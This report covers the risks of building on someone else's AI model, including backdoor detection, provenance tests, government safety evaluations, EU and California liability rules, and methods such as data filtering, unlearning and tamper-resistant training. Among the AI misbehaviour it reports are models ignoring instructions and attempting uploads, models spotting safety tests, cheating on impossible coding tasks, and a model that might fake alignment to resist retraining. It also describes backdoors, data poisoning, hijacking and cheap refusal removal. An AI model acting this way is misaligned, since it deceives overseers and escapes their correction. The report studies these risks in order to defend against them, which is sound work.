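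For unknown traits, the developer can describe the search. A report that auditors spent a certain amount of effort and found nothing is much more informative if the developer also reports how many planted traits the same auditors found in test models. The developer can say that a scanner detected no fixed-phrase backdoor, provided it also reports the scanner's track record and the size of the models the scanner was tested on. If the developer kept the original model, it can report what its own training changed.

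A developer that starts from someone else's weights cannot truthfully say that the model contains no backdoor or hidden trait. No current method can establish this for a large model, and testing alone could never rule out a backdoor built with the signature construction.

Even the narrower claims apply only to the version the developer tested. Storing the weights in 8 bits or training the model further can invalidate those claims, as happened with Perplexity's decensored model and with Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor.

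## What do training records, outside evaluations and the law add?

A developer who builds on a third-party model can learn some things from training records and outside tests that they can't learn from the model's weights. The supplier knows what data it used, and governments have tested several of the most widely reused models. How much the developer can learn depends on whether other people have kept records, run the right tests and published the results.

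### What open data lets a developer check

Hall points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that suppliers of open-weight models don't usually release their training data or code. OLMo 3, from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss research institutions, are exceptions. Their makers publish training data and intermediate checkpoints along with the final weights.

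| What the developer wants to know | With the weights alone | With data and checkpoints too |
|---|---|---|
| When did a habit appear? | The final model has it | Test successive checkpoints to find the stage |
| Was a certain text in the training data? | Hints, such as word-for-word recall | Search for it |
| Did that text cause the habit? | No direct test | Train a checkpoint with and without the text |
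| Did the published data really produce these weights? | No test | Repeat part of the training and compare |

Huang and Cai could trace much of OLMo-3 7B's sycophancy to one 2,000-step stretch of pretraining only because the model's pretraining checkpoints were public. A developer who found the same sycophancy in Kimi K2.5 could measure it but couldn't determine when in training it arose.

Searching the data works best when the developer knows what to look for. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained about 420,000 tokens, or one in every 36 million tokens of a 15-trillion-token collection. If documents average 1,000 tokens, that collection holds 15 billion of them, and a random sample of a million has a 98 percent chance of missing all 250. A search for the trigger would find them at once, but the developer doesn't know what it is.

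Other effects have no recognisable source in the text. The number sequences that passed on a liking for owls and the examples of odd musical tastes that led to broad misalignment both look harmless, so a developer could read every example and approve it. Someone has to test the checkpoints or train again to learn what the training did.

### Testing a model's ancestry

A supplier may not disclose which model it started from. After a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China warned that an AI model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". One of their cases was Cursor's Composer 2. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Composer 2's base model became public only after an independent developer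 identified it.

Câmara proposes an eight-test audit for buyers who can't see a model's weights. The buyer first asks the supplier for the model's base family, licence and training cutoff, and compares the answers with public configuration files. In another test, the buyer counts tokens to work out prices. The counts could also be evidence of the model's ancestry, since models that split many texts identically probably share a tokenizer, but this evidence is weak because unrelated models can use the same tokenizer.

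Anyone who has both sets of weights can do much better. Each feed-forward layer contains thousands of hidden units in an arbitrary order. Shuffling them, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. If two models started from separate random weights, the first unit in one has no special relation to the first unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, each unit usually still resembles its counterpart. A simple measure of this is

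S(π) = Σᵢ cos(aᵢ, b_π(i)),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights leading into unit i in the two models, cos is their cosine similarity, and π is an ordering of the second model's units. The tester compares the score for the actual order with the scores for N random orders. If M of the random orders score at least as high, the p-value is (M + 1)/(N + 1). With 999 random orders and no match, it is 0.001.

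Zhu and colleagues developed tests of this kind in 2025 and correctly identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models. The tests need no training data and take little compute compared with training. The simple version assumes that the two models have the same layout and that nobody has shuffled the units to hide the connection. For harder cases, the researchers first matched units by how they respond to the same text. That version doesn't give an exact p-value, but the researchers could use it to identify the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

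Outsiders can't run these tests on a proprietary product such as Composer 2. The tests would also miss the link between Inkling and Kimi K2.5, because distillation transfers text rather than weights. A developer who identifies a model's ancestor still has to find out what that ancestor learned and what it learned from.

### Replaying the training

A published dataset is good evidence only if the supplier trained on it. One way to prove this is to keep a training record that someone else can replay. During training, the supplier publishes a cryptographic hash of every checkpoint and batch of data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. A verifier later picks a stretch of the run, repeats the training from the checkpoint before it, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

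Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme like this in 2021, called "proof of learning". In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud extended the idea to proving which data produced a model. A model briefly fits the examples it has just seen unusually well, and they used this to check, with little compute, whether a batch belongs where the record puts it. Their experiments used small language models such as GPT-2, so they don't show that the method works on a model with a trillion parameters.

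The amount of checking needed depends on how much of the record is false. Suppose a training run is divided into 1,000 equal stretches and the supplier lied about half of them. Replaying ten at random takes 1 percent of the training compute and has a 99.9 percent chance of exposing the lie. If the supplier lied about only one stretch, replaying ten has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, and a 95 percent chance would require replaying 950.

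Different chips also give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the verifier has to accept small mismatches, which leaves some room for tampering. A cryptographic proof of each training step could avoid this and keep the data secret, but producing one takes far more computation than the step itself.

The supplier must also have kept the record from the start. *K2-Horizon* comes with most of the necessary material. If its 380 checkpoints were evenly spaced, replaying the training between two consecutive checkpoints would mean repeating about 0.26 percent of the full run. A successful replay would show that the data is genuine, but the data could still be harmful, for example if an outsider had added poisoned data to the web crawl.

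### What governments have tested

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker's instructions divert an agent from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as the American frontier models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

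CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model than the one Composer 2 is built on. CAISI found that its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was tested in Chinese, and 7 percent in English.

CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro focused on capability (CAISI, 2026). CAISI placed the model about eight months behind the frontier, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

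CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is closer to what an inheriting developer needs, because the evaluators downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten agentic tasks that involved developing working exploits. Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer, had reported no security or safeguard results of its own.

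CAISI tested the American models with their developers' external filters switched on, and GLM-5.2 without any. The comparison is fair for a company deciding what to download, since the filters don't come with the weights, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from training.

CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 in 8-bit form, as Z.ai seems to, and checked that it still matched Z.ai's published scores on two capability benchmarks. This check doesn't establish that the full-precision weights are equally safe, and Perplexity's decensored model behaved differently in the two forms.

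Harvey's Tenet builds on Kimi K3, which CAISI tested with Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking. On average, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. These results may well matter to a law firm, but they don't show how K3 handles a client's confidential documents.

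Neither the GLM-5.2 evaluation nor the K3 evaluation tested for backdoors or other hidden behaviour. The earlier tests of political talking points did look for an inherited trait, but the evaluators already knew about it. Some conditional behaviour would be fairly easy to look for. An evaluator could give a model the same task many times and change only the customer. Arghire's report on Qwen3-Coder relies on this kind of comparison, between code written for American and Chinese customers.

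Private evaluators add some evidence about how models behave. The security firm Irregular found that Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). But an outside test can show less than it seems to. When Check Point replayed an upload attempted by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, every replay began after the model had started writing the command. As Wes points out, the replays therefore can't show how often the model would begin an upload on a fresh task.

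Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found this in several Chinese models, and that Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent on the laboratory's measure of evaluation awareness. Good behaviour in K2.6's safety tests is therefore weaker evidence about Cosine's coding model, which is built on K2.6.

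Even a useful evaluation may come out too late. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the Commerce Department to publish national-security assessments of advanced Chinese systems within 72 hours. That would help developers choose a base model, but evaluators would have little time to search for rare behaviour.

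### Who is legally responsible after modification?

The European Union's AI Act places documentation and other duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). A modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute generally counts as significant, but CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that compute is only an indicator.

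Kimi K2.5 was trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens, so a third of its training compute would cover about 10 trillion tokens of further training at the same compute per token. Harvey very probably used far less than a third of K3's compute to train its adapter. It is harder to tell whether Cursor's much larger run reached a third without compute figures for both companies' training.

A developer often won't know how much compute went into training the original model. In that case, the cutoff is a third of a fixed legal threshold, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations if the original model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which makes the cutoff about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Otherwise the threshold is 10²³ and the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10²². The Commission expects few modifications to meet the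 cutoff at present, but more in future.

The rule also depends on who does the training. Further training by the original provider is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Cursor could therefore become a new provider by fine-tuning Moonshot's model, while Moonshot could do the same fine-tuning without creating a new model.

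Compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Qi and colleagues undid most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training in six gradient steps. In a more recent case that the House committees cite, someone cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400, as Bot Mutiny reports. Conversely, when Bansal and colleagues used RL to train on mathematics, scores on general benchmarks barely changed. A much longer run of that kind might cross a compute threshold while changing little outside mathematics.

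The Commission could still find a significant change below the threshold because it judges case by case, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Removing refusals from a very capable model might qualify as a change in systemic risk, though a modest change to a legal assistant's character probably wouldn't. The company selling the assistant may still have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, which cover the whole product and not only the model.

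A modifier that becomes a provider takes on these duties only for its own modification. It doesn't have to reconstruct how someone else pretrained the model, so what it can document about pretraining still depends on the original supplier. This leaves a gap for behaviour that neither company's work produces alone, such as Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor.

California's legislature has used compute in a similar way. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A later law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and RL as well as the original run. Adding the stages together avoids having to judge each one separately, but the threshold is high enough to leave out most small modifications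 of open-weight models.

### What companies disclose about their own models

Cursor and Harvey each name the model they started from and report how much their training improved it at coding or legal work. These results help check what each company added, but checking what the model already contained would require different tests, such as asking questions in the supplier's language or searching for conditional behaviour.

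Some relevant evidence is not public. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House inquiry covered the models' origin, data and training. The committees reviewed internal evaluation records and documents from Anysphere (the company behind Cursor), Airbnb and DoorDash, and concluded that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The warning is reasonable, but it applies to any supplier whose data and training are secret.

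*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees recommend a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", along with systematic evaluation of Chinese models. A bill of materials lists a product's components, much as software companies already list the code libraries they use. With one, Cursor's customers could have known about K2.5 from the start. It would also help a company find every affected product when someone discovers a fault in a base model. DoorDash reported making serious use of 25 Chinese model families, and said replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months.

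Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Anysphere has told the committees it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. An American replacement might reduce that risk, but if its supplier also withheld the training data, Anysphere would know no more about how the model acquired its behavior.

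## Can the new developer make alignment go deeper?

A developer that can't find out how an inherited model acquired its behaviour can still try to change that behaviour more thoroughly than ordinary post-training does. Most of the encouraging results come from researchers who controlled the pretraining, so the developer needs to know which of their methods also work when applied after pretraining, and how much of the benefit remains after further training.

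### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead tried to prevent the model from learning it. They removed documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon, then pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and for some of the data a small classifier then decided which of these were harmless enough to keep. The stricter version, using keywords alone, removed 8 to 9 percent of documents. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the training compute, and the models' scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

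The researchers tested the models on facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. They then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens of scientific papers about the missing subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back. The team skipped instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how the filtered models would fare after full assistant training.

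The attack used only 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the pretraining data, and took 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the main obstacle for an attacker, since the dataset and benchmarks they borrowed cost over $200,000 to make. A developer that continued pretraining a filtered model on medical research might accidentally restore some of the knowledge.

Filtering training data works less well on behavior than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful text, and these were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. They suggest this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

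A model can also work out a missing fact from harmless ones. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using invented drugs and effects. They removed every statement of the form "heart failure can be caused by drug B" from the training text but kept statements like "drug B leads to heart failure". A small model trained on this text and then fine-tuned on harmless data still gave harmful answers to 43.2 percent of requests for a drug that causes a given injury. Removing all mention of dangerous effects brought the rate close to zero, but the model's accuracy on safe questions fell from about 73 percent to about 54 percent.

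The new developer can choose a base model whose pretraining data someone else filtered, and it can filter any text it adds, but it can't filter text the model was already trained on.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

The late counterpart to filtering is unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge in a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with a method called circuit breaking, which trains small adapters at several layers. In simplified form, the loss is

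L = ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖² + max(0, cos(h_new(z), h_old(z))),

where x is ordinary text, z is dangerous text, and h_old and h_new are the internal states before and after training. The first term keeps the processing of ordinary text unchanged. The second pushes the states for dangerous text until they are at right angles to the old ones, so that later layers can't use them as before.

Before anyone tampered with the models, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles unrelated to weapons then quickly undid the circuit breaking. Both methods had the same target and were tried on the same kind of model, so this is some of the clearest evidence that a late change can match an early one on ordinary tests and still be much less durable. Some unlearning methods last better than others. With two of those in the earlier birthday experiment, retraining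 could not recover most of the information.

Circuit breaking did better than filtering in one respect, which was resisting prompts that included a passage containing the answer. The filtered models could use the passage, but models with circuit breaking mostly could not. Combining the two methods gave broader protection, but no model withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer. The researchers also tried adding false biology documents late in pretraining and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

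Unlearning may be good enough for a developer that inherits a model, sells access to it and keeps the weights private. Outsiders can't fine-tune the model unless the developer lets them, and the developer can apply the unlearning after all its other training.

### Text about well-behaved AI

If the persona selection model is right, stories about trustworthy AI in the pretraining text should make a good persona more likely. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They generated millions of documents, including news articles, research papers and film summaries, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. They then gave the models questions with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful to the AI. One question asks whether the AI would build a successor loyal to its developers or to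 itself.

The study also tested adding the same kind of text at different stages. One model got it throughout pretraining and another only in midtraining, about the last tenth of pretraining, when developers add higher-quality data. A third finished pretraining normally and then trained on a billion more tokens, half of them from the new documents. All of them then went through the same SFT and DPO. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action, and how much of their advantage over the ordinary model remained after post-training.

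| When the text came | Tokens of new text | Base model | After post-training | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | |
| Throughout pretraining | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 61% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 28% |
| Continued pretraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 45% |

Text added late in training changed the base model most but lost more of its effect in post-training. Even so, continued pretraining ended within two points of training on the documents from the start, although the early version used eleven times as much of the new text. Because of that difference, the comparison doesn't isolate timing. The two late versions used the same amount, and the later one did better. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

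Average scores on seven capability benchmarks fell modestly, from 0.49 to 0.45 with early text and to 0.47 with late text. Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the post-trained models on 728 million tokens of programming examples and multiple-choice questions, and the models' misalignment rates stayed about the same. This is evidence against the elastic pull that Ji and colleagues predicted, at least for harmless training. But narrow training on bad medical or financial advice made all the models broadly misaligned, whatever text they had been pretrained on.

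A developer that inherits a true base model could copy the late version with little compute. A developer that inherits a finished assistant would add the documents after someone else's post-training, which Tice and colleagues did not test. It might then have to repeat some of that post-training to restore the model's behavior as an assistant.

### What happens after reinforcement learning

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a less encouraging test of the late approach. The company trained one copy of a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice's documents about good AI behaviour, and another copy on the same amount about bad behaviour. A third copy received neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions.

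On Tice's own questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On five of seven conversation tests, the model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad examples scored about the same, and both generally did as well as or better than the model that had seen neither. On tests of agents, such as whether a model cheats on an impossible coding task, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

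One possible reason is that both kinds of document about misalignment make the topic more prominent to the model, whatever the AI in the story does. The model would then have learned more about the topic of the tests than about which character to be. The result also suggests that Tice's multiple-choice questions overstate the benefit for a product like Cursor's, which acts through tools after a long RL run.

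OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its experiment can't show whether the documents would make safety training work better. OpenAI also tested only adding them late. Their effect might survive RL better if they were spread throughout pretraining, but a developer who starts from someone else's pretrained model couldn't do that.

### Teaching a model to check itself

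Li and colleagues changed both the form and the content of the pretraining text. They split each document into segments of up to about a hundred words and inserted a small classifier's verdict after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. After an unsafe segment they also inserted an end-of-text token, so the model learned to stop there. They used the same format in post-training, and the finished model judged its own answers as it wrote them.

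This resembles Qi and colleagues' training on recovery from a harmful opening, but it covers the model's whole pretraining corpus. To test whether this was needed, Li and colleagues trained another 1.7-billion-parameter model on verdicts only in post-training. It caught 80.4 percent of unsafe responses, while the model trained on verdicts in both stages caught 91.2 percent, with slightly more false alarms. Both stayed safe after harmless fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, the checking behaviour soon disappeared from the model trained on verdicts only in post-training, but it was much more persistent in the model trained on them in both stages.

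That persistence depended on help from the company running the model. The researchers mixed about 30 examples from the model's own SFT data into the fine-tuning, and when running the model they added a marker that prompted it to begin with a verdict. With this help, the model complied with none of the harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning and 7 percent after harmful fine-tuning. Without it, the model complied with 20.75 and 79.5 percent. An ordinary model had complied with more than 75 percent after harmful fine-tuning, even with examples from its own SFT data mixed in, so most of the benefit disappears once someone else controls the training.

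A cooperative new developer could keep the benefit if the supplier provided the examples and explained the format. It could also add verdicts to an ordinary inherited model in post-training, but harmful fine-tuning soon removes a habit learned this way. Labelling a whole corpus is expensive. Li and colleagues suggest that labelling only the later part might be enough for larger models, but they have not tested this.

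### Is earlier always better?

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, varying when they added safety material to the data. They added it from the start, after 20 percent of the training, after 60 percent, or never. Before the addition, the models saw only safe text. The added material included harmful documents rewritten to explain the danger, conversations with refusals, and, in some versions, a special token that marked harmful content.

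With ordinary sampling, starting after 20 or 60 percent produced the safest base models and assistants. Models trained only on safe text were the least safe as base models. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, a start at 20 percent worked best. An early start worked best, however, when decoding used a method that drops possible continuations if the model predicts the harmful-content token next.

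A probe on the last layer separated harmful text from safe text most cleanly when the material was included from the start of training, particularly in the versions with the special token. The model with the clearest representation of harm wasn't the safest in ordinary use, but it became the safest when the decoding method used that representation. This fits the earlier evidence that models often represent information they don't use in their answers.

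Models that started training on safety text earlier also saw more of it in total. Sam and colleagues point out that this can't explain why models that started in the middle often did best. But even the latest starting point left 240 billion tokens of pretraining, far more than most developers who inherit a model could afford, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer can wait until pretraining is over.

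### Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

Some researchers have tried to make the finished model itself resistant to later training. A prominent method, TAR, simulates attacks while it trains the model. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that minimise

L_ability(θ) + λ · mean over attacks a of L_safety(a(θ)),

where a(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack and λ sets how much safety counts. The model should remain useful now and still be safe after someone has tampered with it. An inheriting developer can apply this without the pretraining data, but the training covers only attacks similar to the simulated ones.

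Developers of such safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best result from outside testers is several hundred, according to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). One reason for the gap is that an attack may fail because its settings are poor. Hossain's team therefore tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth.

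On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, all 21 models, including five with special safeguards, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The safeguard TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from 0.45 to about 0.18. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Another safeguard, CRL, preserved the model's ability, but the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks was 0.85, the same as with no safeguard. When the researchers applied seven methods to three models themselves, none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving ability.

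The safeguards worked better against a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2 percent of the data, and tuned the safeguards against it. A method called Booster then reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, although it helped Llama-3-8B much less. A company can impose such limits when customers fine-tune a model on its servers, but not when it publishes the weights. Against the full-strength attack, models with the tuned safeguards still scored 0.82 or worse for harmfulness.

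### Moving to a base with a known history

A developer can also use the inherited model only as a teacher, training a different base model on its answers after reading and filtering them. The base could be one whose training data is public, such as OLMo 3. Backdoors or odd habits in the teacher's weights could then reach the new model only through that text. For example, the student models that CTGT trained on DeepSeek's answers to financial problems did not pick up its political censorship.

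Distillation can also leave out dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues robustly suppressed unwanted abilities in a 2025 experiment by distilling models on filtered data. The experiment was a small proof of concept. Its student models had up to 500 million parameters and were tested with at most 500 steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

What the developer gives up depends on the two bases. Distillation can pass on a good deal of skill in the subjects it covers, but the student relies on its own base for everything else. The larger OLMo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, compared with about a trillion for Kimi K2.5. Cursor chose K2.5 for its knowledge of code, so switching to OLMo 3 would probably sacrifice that knowledge. Known training data may also contain harmful text, though the developer could at least search for it.

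### When depth is a drawback

Making alignment harder to change also makes its mistakes harder to correct. Perplexity was able to train a Chinese model to discuss subjects it had previously refused because the restriction was fairly easy to remove. A supplier that knew how to make refusals durable could have protected that censorship as effectively as a refusal to help with weapons. Excessive caution would be equally hard to correct, and so would a character whose values turned out to be wrong.

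Tice's experiments include a small example of a bad trait that lasts. Models trained on documents about misbehaving AI during midtraining or continued pretraining chose the misaligned action about 45 percent of the time after post-training, ten percentage points more often than the ordinary model. Spreading the same kind of text throughout pretraining instead lowered the rate to 26.9 percent. Tice and colleagues suspect that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, but they don't have a firm explanation.

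The best argument for depth concerns models that resist correction. A model that acquired a bad goal early in post-training might pretend to be aligned so that further training would not change the goal. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model whose values are already close to the intended ones when post-training starts would be less likely to acquire such a goal, but they did not test this. Their suggestion supports giving a model good values early, which is different from making those values hard for people to change.

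A developer can want alignment that covers unfamiliar situations and lasts through a whole answer without wanting it to withstand all further training. Li's reflections come close to this, since they hold up while the company running the model supports them and weaken when it stops. That weakening is useful when someone later trains the model to correct an error, but it is a flaw when an attacker does the training. With open weights, both have the same access, and none of these safeguards can distinguish between them.

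Suppliers therefore have to decide which traits to make durable. Filtering out knowledge of biological weapons does little harm to most later developers, and the few with a legitimate need for it can put the relevant documents in the prompt. If a supplier made a political slant equally durable, the next developer's only practical remedy might be to choose another model.
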